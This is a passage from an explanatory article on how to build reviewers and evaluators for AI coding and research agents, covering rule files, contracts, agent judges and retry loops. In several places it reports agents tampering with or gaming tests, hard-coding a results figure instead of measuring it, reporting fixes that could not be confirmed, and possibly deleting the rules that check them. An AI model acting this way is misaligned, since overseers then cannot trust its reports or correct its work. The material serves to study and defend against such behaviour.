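| Rules for one part of the code | `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | The nearest `AGENTS.md` | An instruction file that lists the paths it covers |

Since July 2026, Copilot has also read `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`, so a team can use the same files with both reviewers, though the files may not have the same effect on each. Anthropic's example file tells reviewers how to begin their summary, but GitHub says Copilot does not support instructions that change the overview comment.

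The code editor Cursor keeps the rules for its reviewer, Bugbot, in a separate file named `BUGBOT.md`. Bugbot always reads the one at the top of the repository, then adds any others in the folders above each changed file. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Does Bugbot respect .cursor/rules or only BUGBOT.md?* recommends keeping coding rules and review rules in different files and linking both to one document of shared standards. The team then has to update a shared rule only once.

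The approach works only if the reviewer opens the link, and a team may not notice if it doesn't. In an earlier thread, *Applying shared coding guidelines across multiple repos with Bugbot*, a user who had been unhappy with Bugbot's reviews without knowing why learned that it had never opened the files their `BUGBOT.md` referred to. Copilot had a similar problem with long files. It read only the first 4,000 characters, so rules further down had no effect until GitHub (2026) removed the limit in June. Copilot still does not follow links to outside websites.

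Srikanth suggests checking that a rule works by trying it on three pull requests: one that breaks the rule, one that looks similar but is acceptable, and one unrelated to it. The reviewer should comment only on the first.

### Contracts agreed before the work

General rules cannot specify what a particular new feature should do. The Anthropic engineer's first harness for full-stack applications (the software that assigns roles to the models and passes files between them) had a planning agent that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The engineer kept this specification general because a wrong technical detail at that stage could cause errors in everything built from it. But a feature described only as "a level editor" is too vague to test, so the worker and the evaluator agreed on a contract before the worker wrote any code.

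They did this for each sprint, a stage of the build that covered one feature:

1. The worker wrote a file proposing what it would build and how to verify that it worked.
2. The evaluator read the proposal, checked that it described the right thing, and replied in the same file or a new one.
3. The two continued until they agreed.
4. The worker built the feature, and the evaluator tested the running application against the contract.

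The planner's specification for a retro video game maker had 16 features and ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint contained the 27 criteria for the level editor. In addition to the contracts, every sprint had to meet the engineer's own minimum scores for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, which the agents could not negotiate.

The evaluator's bug reports were specific because the criteria were, so the worker could act on them without investigating further. The game maker also worked better than one built by a single agent, in which the characters did not respond to the controls. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contracts, because the single agent also lacked a planner and an evaluator, and its run cost less than a twentieth as much.

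A contract also gives the worker a say in how the evaluator will test its work. The worker might propose only checks that it expects to pass. The standard then depends on the evaluator noticing what is missing, which is risky when the evaluator is lenient by default. A person could reduce this risk by reading the contract before work starts, or by listing a few requirements that every contract must include.

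The engineer later dropped the sprints and their contracts because a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, could build an application without dividing the work this way. The evaluator then judged the application at the end of the build, and could still refer to the specification. When the agents built a music studio, it objected that users could not drag clips along the timeline, a feature the specification required.

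### Who may weaken a standard

When a standard is a file in the repository, anyone who can edit the repository, which may include the worker, can weaken it. A coding agent that keeps failing a rule about tests could delete the rule in the same pull request as its code. Whether the deletion affects the review depends on whether the reviewer reads the file from the *base branch*, the version of the project that will receive the changes, or the *head branch*, the version that already contains them.

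Copilot used to read its instructions from the base branch, but GitHub (2026) switched it to the head branch in July. A team can now try out a new rule in a pull request before adopting it, but a pull request can also change the rules for its own review. Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code on GitHub pull requests now restores the `.claude` folder, which holds some of its settings, from the base branch before Claude starts, according to *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in OSV's database of software vulnerabilities. This protects a `CLAUDE.md` file inside the folder from changes in the pull request, but not one at the top of the repository.

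Reading the rules from the base branch is safer when the worker is an agent, because the team has already accepted those rules. A team whose reviewer reads the head branch can get similar protection by requiring a person to approve every change to the rules. Teams can also keep some rules outside the repository. Cursor's "team rules", for example, are in an online dashboard, where an agent that can edit only the code cannot change them.

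An organisation can also install its own `CLAUDE.md` on all its developers' computers, and individual users cannot turn it off. But Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code combines all the `CLAUDE.md` files instead of replacing one with another, and that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. A project file could therefore still undermine the organisation's rules. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends technical restrictions instead of written instructions.

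Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, protects its built-in standard more directly. Its reviewer compares Claude's claims with the record of what ran. According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, it looks for problems such as a result that Claude reports but never computed, or a citation that does not support the claim. Users can add checks in the settings, but these cannot remove or weaken the built-in ones. A chemist might add a check that every yield has a unit, but could not tell the reviewer to ignore unsupported citations.

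Users can still switch off automatic reviews for a session. Claude can also answer a finding by explaining why it does not apply, so someone has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

A fixed minimum suits checks that apply to nearly all work, such as whether a reported calculation took place, but it is less suited to setting priorities. A team working on a prototype has good reason to ignore problems that would be serious in a banking system, and `REVIEW.md` lets it do so.

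### Whether workers should see the criteria

The simplest reason to show workers the criteria is that they can't reliably meet requirements they haven't seen. In the web-design experiment, seeing the criteria improved even the first page. Sharing criteria can also prevent repeated mistakes. Anthropic advises teams to add a rule to `CLAUDE.md` when a review catches something about the code that Claude should have taken into account, so that the next worker starts with that rule.

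The argument against showing a worker the criteria is that it may aim to pass the check instead of meeting the goal. The best evidence comes from coding, where the criteria are often tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as a real user would, without adding requirements to the written specification.

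All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, for instance, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its commands worked separately but not together. A compiler that had memorised the answers to the visible tests passed 97 percent of them and none of the hidden ones. An evaluator with only the visible tests would have accepted both programs.

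Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from programs whose parts did not fit together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not prove that a worker gamed the tests. Hidden tests are useful either way, since a program that fails them is faulty.

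Zhao and colleagues also expanded the visible set with tests that combined features, while keeping the same hidden tests for the final score. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that more visible tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks a clear target, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

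*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested for deliberate cheating by changing tests to contradict the written task. A worker could normally pass only by ignoring the task or tampering with the tests. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of one set of these impossible tasks when it could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to nearly zero for the models tried, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their performance and prevented tampering, although some found other ways to cheat.

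The drop to nearly zero is partly a result of the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly satisfy a wrong test it has never seen, so it does not show that hiding tests makes agents more honest. Clearer instructions also reduced cheating. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated more than 85 percent of the time under loose instructions, but only 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. With the same prompt, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33 percent of the time. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

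Withheld tests can also miss cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) withheld 30 percent of the tests for each task, up to ten. Agents often combined a general solution with shortcuts, so they passed many of the withheld tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, judges that read the code detected this better than the withheld tests.

It is less clear how far these results apply to written rubrics. A worker can run a test hundreds of times and adjust its code until it passes, but it usually gets only a few verdicts from a judge. But a criterion such as "explains the main risks" leaves more room for an answer that merely looks right, and the model that Roy and colleagues told to exploit written criteria often succeeded. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model reads a rubric and tries to write the highest-scoring answer, honest or not. Both tests are designed to find the worst case,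 whereas an ordinary worker is not told to deceive the judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the same model's answers with and without the rubric in its prompt, a setup closer to everyday use. Both sets of answers are scored against the rubric, so a higher score could mean a better answer or one that fits the rubric more closely. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to give worker agents all, some or none of a rubric and have people who had never seen it judge the results.

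Until there is such evidence, a reasonable compromise is to share the requirements and withhold the cases used to check them. SpecBench does this. Agents learn from its specification that features must work together, but not which combinations the hidden tests contain. For a research report, the worker could know that every quotation must match its source, but not which quotations the evaluator will check.

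A withheld case stops being independent once the worker has received feedback on it and revised its work. An evaluator that grades several drafts therefore needs new cases for each round, or a few saved for the final round.

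## How an evaluator examines the work

An evaluator with a clear criterion still has to find out whether the work meets it. An agent judge does this through the loop of checks described earlier, which You and colleagues write as

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T).

The policy π is the rule for choosing each check. Ω returns the result, u adds it to the state, and g turns the final state s_T into a verdict.

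A log printed by Zhuge and colleagues provides a criterion to try this on. A user wanted a program that detects objects in images, and asked the worker to save the program's accuracy, measured as mean average precision (mAP), in a results file. The worker wrote a script that set mAP to 0.0, with a comment that a real calculation should replace the number, and then saved it. If that script ran, an evaluator could check for a measured mAP like this:

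| Check | Result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the results file | It exists | The worker saved something in the right place |
| Open the file | "mAP: 0.0000" | There is a figure, but zero is suspicious |
| Find the code that wrote the figure | The script sets it to 0.0 | Nobody measured it, so the criterion fails |

An evaluator that stopped after the first check would pass the work, and one that stopped after the second might conclude that the program detects objects badly when nobody had tested that.

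The policy can be a fixed list of checks, a plan made for the task, or a new choice after every result. Only choosing after every result would reliably lead to the third check here, since the zero gave a reason to read the code. But more checks also create more chances to go wrong. You et al. point out that an evaluator may look up the wrong claim or misread a result, and that its verdict can then appear well supported when it isn't.

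### The 2024 experiment and later results

Zhuge and colleagues tested an agent judge on 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three coding systems, all running GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three people marked each requirement as met or unmet, then debated their differences until they agreed on an answer key. The agent judge mapped the project's files, located those that a requirement referred to, read them and gave a verdict. A plain judge marked the same work but could not choose what to read. The table shows how often each evaluator matched the answer key, in percent.

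| Evaluator | MetaGPT's work | GPT-Pilot's work | OpenHands' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 84 | 65 | 60 |
| Agent judge | 89 | 84 | 90 |
| Plain judge with a record of the worker's actions | 69 | 72 | 71 |
| Agent judge with the same record | 92 | 87 | 90 |
| One person (average of three) | 89 | 85 | 86 |
| Majority vote of the three people | 95 | 94 | 94 |

MetaGPT met only 22 percent of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people on 78 percent of them. This makes its column less informative than the other two. Without the record, the plain judge credited OpenHands with meeting 11 percent of the requirements, while people credited it with 43 percent. Judges are usually too lenient, but this one rejected good work, probably because it had not seen the evidence. With the record, it also credited OpenHands with 43 percent, but it agreed with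 people on only 71 percent of the individual requirements, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out in the total.

Much of the agent judge's advantage came from finding the right files. On OpenHands' work, its verdicts matched people's 65 percent of the time when it had only its question-answering component, 76 percent with a map of the project added, 82 percent when it could also read files, and 90 percent when it could also locate the relevant ones. Adding a memory of its earlier verdicts did not help. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that accepting one requirement made the judge too likely to accept others that depended on it.

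The comparison with people is weakened because the three human judges had helped write the paper and had produced the answer key themselves, and at least one of them judged the code without running it. The agent judge was cheaper, taking about two hours and $31 in model calls, compared with 86.5 hours of human work.

Later results are more mixed. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three models trained to reason about answers without tools. Only one agentic judge clearly beat the others on one benchmark, and on another a model without tools narrowly came first. But judges on these benchmarks choose between two finished answers, which leaves little to inspect. Agentic judges have done well when the work includes files they can open. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), one agreed with experts on 96.4 percent of 1,152 decisions about financial spreadsheets, and in *SkillForgeBench* (2026), another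 agreed with people on 96 percent of decisions about agents following written procedures. Both judges used far stronger models than were available in 2024, so these figures do not show how much the tools contributed.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) varied the tools more directly. Judges decided whether long recordings of computer use satisfied an instruction, and either received the whole recording at once or searched it with a coding agent's tools. With tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong work, rose from 68.6 to 80.9 percent. For Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, it fell from 77.6 to 70.4 percent, mainly because Qwen began to reject correct work. The two models used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. The cases were also deliberately hard, and GPT-5.5 scored 92.6 percent on an easier set.

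### How the available evidence changes the errors

An evaluator that sees only screenshots can accept failed steps and reject completed ones. *WindowsWorld* (2026) describes a judge that accepted steps because the worker's actions looked successful, although another window covered the part of the screen that would have shown they had failed. The judge also rejected steps that the worker had completed, because the worker had since minimised the relevant window.

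A full record of actions can settle such cases and reveal damage that the finished product hides, but decisive steps are easy to miss in a long record. In one 195-step recording from Lù and colleagues, the requested work was complete, but someone had also published a changelog that the instruction did not ask for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the work. In another recording, of 115 steps, a logo was drawn with a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction called for. The later recolouring and export went as requested, so the logo looked finished.

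An evaluator that operates the program can check things that code and screenshots don't show, such as whether a form still works on its third page. Its scores are also harder to inflate by writing longer code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), models trained on the scores of judges that read code and fixed screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code. This did not happen with a judge whose evidence included recordings of the running web application.

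Some behaviour appears only in particular situations, which may never arise unless the evaluator creates them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, tested this in a life-simulation game, where the evaluator played one member of a family and the workers played the others. To find out whether a character keeps its word, for example, the evaluator could ask it to fetch a coffee and watch what it did next. The loop for one criterion was:

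1. Inspect the scene, the characters' relationships and recent events with read-only tools.
2. Plan a situation that would test the criterion, and decide what would count as a pass or a failure.
3. Create the situation by talking and moving as an ordinary character.
4. Record the reply and what the character does afterwards.
5. Give a verdict if the evidence is sufficient, or try a different situation.

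This evaluator could give a pass or fail verdict in 92 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for a plain judge that read a finished record and 54 percent for an agent judge that could search the record. The three matched human labels 70, 33 and 40 percent of the time, respectively, with "insufficient evidence" counted as a mismatch. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that when the agent judge did reach a verdict, it matched the human labels about as often as the evaluator inside the game. It mostly lacked evidence. On handling conflict, for instance, it reached a verdict in only 22 percent of cases, because the characters rarely quarrelled on their own.

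The worker's reasoning is riskier to show. It may help the evaluator find where a mistake began, but *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that a confident style of reasoning can by itself lead judges to overestimate how often an agent succeeds. A developer can measure the reasoning's influence on a particular judge by having it judge the same answers with and without the reasoning and seeing which verdicts change, as in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026).

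### What a fresh context window shows and hides

An evaluator that starts in a fresh context window doesn't see the worker's reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how much this helps on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the pieces and then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

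| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the work | 28.6 |
| Same session | The work and the conversation behind it | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original prompt | 23.8 |
| Second review in the same session | All of the conversation and the first review | 21.7 |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported the lead over a single review as significant too, but Song withdrew that finding after excluding one same-session run whose records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. The fresh session had also ranked first in only one of the three runs.

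In all four conditions, fewer than 30 percent of the planted errors were found. The true share may be somewhat higher, because an automatic rule matched complaints to errors by location and keywords and could have missed complaints that used different words. Khullar and colleagues provide stronger evidence for using a fresh context window. They found that models separate good patches from bad ones more reliably in a new conversation, though they studied how models rate work rather than how they search for errors.

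A reviewer that starts with a fresh context window and receives only the work also isn't told what the user asked for, so it may report a deliberate choice as a mistake or miss a requirement that the worker left out. In Song's experiment, the fresh reviewer found 13 percent of the errors that concerned whether the work suited its intended setting, compared with 18 percent for the same-session reviewer. Supplying the original prompt did not help, as the reviewer that received it found only 9 percent. Song did not test whether these small differences were more than chance.

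An evaluator that starts with a fresh context window can still receive material to help it judge the work. The grader of the charging brief, for example, received the rubric and could open the cited pages. A reasonable rule is to give the evaluator the task, the criteria and the record of what happened, but leave out the worker's arguments for why its output is good.

### Checks by a program and checks by a model

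When a criterion concerns the state of a file or application, a program can often read that state directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compared such programs with a model judge on 120 completed desktop tasks that people had also marked. The programs read saved files, databases and application APIs. One checked that the collection "Vision" was directly inside the collection "Papers" in the reference manager Zotero. The judge had the same checklist. It read the worker's log, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined their screenshots. It could also request more screenshots.

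The programs matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge did so on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the programs matched 97.3 percent of the time and the judge 92.2 percent, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

The judge's errors often came from details that are tiny or invisible on a screen. In one spreadsheet, the worker typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task required the two words in adjacent cells. The result looked almost right in a screenshot, but a program could read each cell's exact contents from the workbook. In terminal tasks, the decisive error message had sometimes scrolled out of view.

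The programs did better partly because they could query the workbook. A model judge with the same access would also have found the two words in one cell. Wei and colleagues had also already used a model judge to find and repair faults in the programs. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people 85.2 percent of the time on the same 120 tasks, not far above the judge's 79 percent. Afterwards they agreed 94.1 percent of the time.

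In one case, a worker had correctly tagged three photos in darktable, a photo editor, but the program looked for the tags in a database where darktable no longer stored them, so it marked four of the ten checks as failed. The judge could see the tags on the screen. In 159 of 450 trial runs, the program and a model disagreed on at least one criterion, and the program was wrong in 76 of those. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76.

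There are other criteria that such programs cannot check. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes as intended. Alignment and layout are similarly hard to check. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with at least one criterion that their programs could not fully check, and left those tasks out of the benchmark. A program can also check something narrower than the actual requirement. Inspecting a recipe file cannot establish that the dish tastes good, and one check on a musical arrangement tests whether the score has at least 52 notes, which would be true even if many were the wrong pitch.

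Programs and judges can disagree even more in other settings. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared the two on 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark with airline and retail tasks, and found that they agreed on only 56 percent. In 20 percent of cases only the judge passed the episode, and in about 24 percent only the program did. The judge gave the same verdict 98 percent of the time when asked twice, so its differences from the program were stable, but this consistency doesn't show which of the two was right.

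Wei and colleagues use programs to give the final scores. When a model judge disagrees with a program, the disagreement helps them find cases in which the program is wrong. They use a judge for visual criteria that a program cannot settle.

### When the evaluator sees a shortened record

Agents' records are often too long to pass on in full, so a harness may shorten them before an evaluator sees them. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how this affects verdicts. They took existing records from four benchmarks and hid parts of them in three ways, without changing the work, the criterion or the evaluator. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full record, 31.0 percent became wrong or unusable when a single named action replaced several smaller ones. The figure was 30.9 percent when the evaluator saw a delegated agent's result but not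 the steps that produced it, and 20.3 percent when part of the earlier history was missing.

These figures include *abstentions*, evaluations that produce no judgment. The type of failure depended on how the evaluator worked. The table gives the results when one action represented several, again as a percentage of the verdicts that had been correct on the full record.

| Method | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
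|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8 | 0.7 |
| Identify the evidence first, then judge | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| Do the same, then audit the verdict | 9.4 | 39.9 |

The direct judge lost the fewest correct verdicts overall but made the most mistakes. An evaluator that could request hidden steps still lost 25 percent of its correct verdicts. If the evidence for a verdict is hidden, declining to give one may be the right response, as long as the harness then looks further instead of counting it as a pass.

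Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2 percent of those that had survived. In a smaller test, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23 to 33 percent, so some of the losses came from unstable judges rather than missing evidence. Restoring only the names of the actions recovered 34 to 54 percent, and restoring everything recovered 74 to 83 percent. A harness that shortens records should therefore keep the originals where the evaluator can retrieve them.

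The history test also removed more information than ordinary summarising would, because it replaced the missing events with a marker that didn't describe them. A summary made for the evaluator can improve its verdicts. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a separate step extracted the relevant evidence from screenshots before passing it to a judge. The judge agreed with people 89 to 97 percent of the time when given the extracted evidence, and 58 to 72 percent of the time when given the raw images. However, if the extraction step records something incorrectly, the judge can't correct it because it doesn't have the image.

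### Checking claims and redoing the work

Even with a complete record, an evaluator can check only some things. The reviewer in Claude Science, for example, reads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran. It can detect a number in a response that differs from the one in the file, a step of the plan that Claude skipped, or a reference whose identifier leads to a different article. But Anthropic states that the reviewer does not rerun analyses. It can object when a conclusion does not follow from the method, but it does not judge whether the method suited the research question.

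Suppose Claude reports an average of 4.2, and the record shows a script that printed 4.2. The claim would match the record, and rerunning the script would give the same number, even if the script left out a third of the measurements by mistake. To find the mistake, the evaluator would have to read the script closely or write its own calculation from the raw data, which can take as much work as the original analysis.

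Comparing claims with the record takes much less effort, and it catches an important kind of error. In a very small study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) checked ten code fixes that an agent had reported on their own platform and could not confirm four of them at the place the agent had named. The harness has to keep the record itself, because if the worker writes it, the evaluator is only comparing one of the worker's claims with another.

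## From verdict to revision, acceptance or stop

Once an evaluator has reached a verdict, the harness can accept the work, send it back for revision or give up. Outcomes, the Anthropic feature behind the charging brief, repeats these steps:

1. The worker reads the task description and writes a draft.
2. The harness starts a new grader, which reads the rubric and inspects the draft.
3. The grader gives a verdict on each criterion and explains any failures.
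4. If the draft meets the rubric, the loop ends. If it doesn't, the harness sends the explanation to the worker, which revises the draft, and the loop returns to step 2.

The developer can limit the number of rounds. According to Anthropic, the default is three and the maximum is 20. Each round ends in one of five results.

| Result | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The draft meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
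| Needs revision | The draft falls short | The worker starts another round |
| Limit reached | The last permitted draft still falls short | The worker gets one closing turn, with no further grading |
| Failed | The rubric does not fit the work | The session goes idle |
| Interrupted | A user or program stopped the work | The user can set a new outcome |

Only "satisfied" means the grader accepted the work. Files the worker has written are still available after the other endings, so a program that downloads them without reading the result could deliver a draft the grader had just rejected.

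A new grader checks the whole draft each time, which can catch a revision that breaks something else but also repeats work. In the charging run, the graders checked all six citations in each of the three rounds, although only one citation was ever at fault. Nowicki and Bhat recommend telling the grader what to ignore and asking it to report each failure in one line, with what is wrong and how to fix it. If run after run reaches the limit with the same kind of complaint, they conclude that the worker can't act on the feedback and more rounds won't help.

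Claude Code has a simpler loop, called `/goal`. Anthropic says that after each turn, a small, fast model reads the goal and the conversation so far and decides whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. The loop also stops if Claude keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using a tool. This catches a stalled worker but would miss one that keeps editing files without improving them.

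Many loops end after a single check. *ATLAS* (2026) tested a method that alternates criticism with revision and found that the critic accepted the first draft on most questions.

Anthropic reports that Outcomes raised agents' success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On its internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4 percent for Word documents and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint presentations. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, the extra cost, or how it decided that a task had succeeded. Because the baseline was itself a loop, the 10-point figure does not measure the gain over a single draft. *Verify by Doing* (2026) measures one part of the benefit, the evaluator's ability to make its own inspections. When the evaluator could only read existing records, the average score on the benchmark AutomationBench fell by 2.7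 percentage points.

### How good the accepted work is

The value of a loop depends on how much of the work it accepts is correct. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Of all attempts, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The correct share of accepted work is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

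For the evaluator in the earlier example, p = 0.7, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, which gives 0.63/0.72 = 87.5 percent. The table compares this evaluator with three others that receive the same work. The last column is the average number of attempts per acceptance, 1/(pt + (1 − p)f).

| t | f | Correct share of accepted work | Attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 88.6% | 1.3 |
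| 0.9 | 0.1 | 95.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 93.3% | 2.2 |

Accepting every correct piece of work barely improves the result, whereas lowering f from 0.3 to 0.1 removes nearly two-thirds of the errors. This is because the evaluator multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong work by t/f. The worker produces 7 correct attempts for every 3 wrong ones, and t/f is 3 here, so the evaluator accepts 7 correct pieces for every wrong one. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 multiplies that ratio by only 1.1, but lowering f to 0.1 triples it.

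Even the evaluator in the last row, which rejects 40 percent of correct work, accepts a better selection than the original evaluator does, though it needs more attempts. Nowicki and Bhat likewise point out that a grader that is too strict adds a round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop before the bad version is fixed.

This reasoning applies only when the agent has another attempt available. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5 percent. When a model judge filtered those attempts, the share fell to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no chance to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small labelled sample, used no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two attempts, and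 a stricter judge for four or more.

### Retries and revisions

Suppose the harness discards every rejected attempt and the worker starts again from nothing, up to N times. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that the evaluator accepts any one attempt, here 0.72. The worker reaches attempt k only if the evaluator has rejected the previous k − 1, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹, and attempt k then produces accepted, correct work with probability pt. Adding up all N attempts gives

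share of tasks with accepted, correct work = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the 87.5 percent from before, and the second is the chance that the evaluator accepts an output within N attempts. Iyengar proves a more general version for several workers.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
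| 3 | 85.6% | 12.2% | 2.2% |
| No limit | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

Retries complete more tasks, but one in eight accepted pieces is wrong however many retries are allowed. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction on 144 pairings of a solver model and a checker model. They predicted the gain from retries by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were correct, which gives 17.5 points in the example. The predictions tracked the actual gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

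The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. If the worker instead always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30, the first round still produces 63 correct and 9 wrong acceptances. But the worker then keeps retrying the tasks it cannot solve until the evaluator accepts a wrong answer. After three attempts, the evaluator has accepted wrong work on about 20 of them, and the correct share of accepted work has fallen to 78 percent. With no limit on attempts, it falls to 70 percent, the same as with no evaluator.

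Real tasks lie between these extremes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all 128 problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96 percent of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61 percent, because it almost always failed on 44 of them. Asking another judge may not help with the remaining errors, since a third of the wrong answers on a related benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges.

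*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calculates how many attempts are worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does harm. The study used incomplete tests to evaluate solutions to programming problems, gave each correct program a value of 1, and subtracted up to 8 for each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero, even if computation was free. In the example with equally hard tasks, another attempt is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong acceptance is less than seven times the value of a correct one. When tasks differ in difficulty, the easy ones tend to be accepted first, so this threshold falls with every round as the remaining tasks get harder. The models in the study are old, but any evaluator that sometimes accepts wrong answers faces the same problem.

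#### What feedback adds

Criticism can change both p, the chance that the worker's next attempt is correct, and f, the chance that the evaluator accepts a faulty one. If useful feedback raises p from 70 to 85 percent on the second attempt, 94 percent of the work accepted in that round will be correct. But the worker may also learn to satisfy the evaluator without fixing the fault. If p stays at 70 percent and f doubles to 60 percent, the share of accepted work that is correct drops to 78 percent.

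Measurements suggest that the first one or two rounds of criticism bring most of the benefit. In *SEPAL* (2026), one round raised average accuracy from 72.6 to 75.9 percent. It turned 6.5 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 3.2 percent from right to wrong. Three more rounds added only 0.4 points, because new mistakes cancelled most of the new corrections.

*Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model revised instruction files for agents. The success rate rose from 67.3 percent to 70.7 and then 76.6 percent over the first two revisions, and fell to 75.3 percent after the third. The percentages imply about 150 tasks, so the final drop was about two tasks and could be chance. In *OpenSkill* (2026), where a model wrote the tests that guided revision, performance peaked after a few rounds and fell when more were allowed. The paper attributes the fall to overfitting,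 meaning the revisions fitted the verifier's feedback better than the real task.

Accurate criticism doesn't guarantee a good revision. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites an experiment in which models kept their wrong answers even after receiving targeted critiques written with access to the correct answers. The detail in the feedback can matter less than the decision to accept or reject a change. In one variant of their pilot, Park and Choi withheld the measurements and told the agent only whether the evaluator had accepted each change. The average result was 110, compared with 113 when the agent saw the measurements, so most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes.

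A harness can also have the worker start over instead of revising. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that, for code, the better choice depends on the model. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models revise their own answers up to five times and found little new information after the first pass. It recommends using the computation for independent attempts or outside checks instead. Revision makes sense in a case like the charging brief, where the grader named one unsuitable source and the worker could replace it without rewriting the rest.

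### Anthropic's full-stack runs

Prithvi Rajasekaran, the Anthropic engineer who ran the web-design experiment, later used an evaluator in a harness that built whole applications. The harness combined the planner and worker described earlier with an evaluator that used a browser tool to click through the running program and test its interface, API and database. The first version, in which the worker and evaluator agreed on a contract for each feature, ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

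A single agent built a retro game maker that looked roughly as expected, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters did not respond. The code connecting them to the running game was broken, and nothing in the interface pointed to the fault. Given the same one-sentence request, the harness produced a game maker that worked, although one character overlapped the platform it landed on and a wall in an AI-designed level was too high to jump.

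According to Anthropic's figures, as given in the blog summary *anthropic agent harness design*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, more than 20 times as much. Rajasekaran compared only one run of each, and the harness attempted a much larger project, so the bug reports are better evidence of what the evaluator contributed than the finished programs are.

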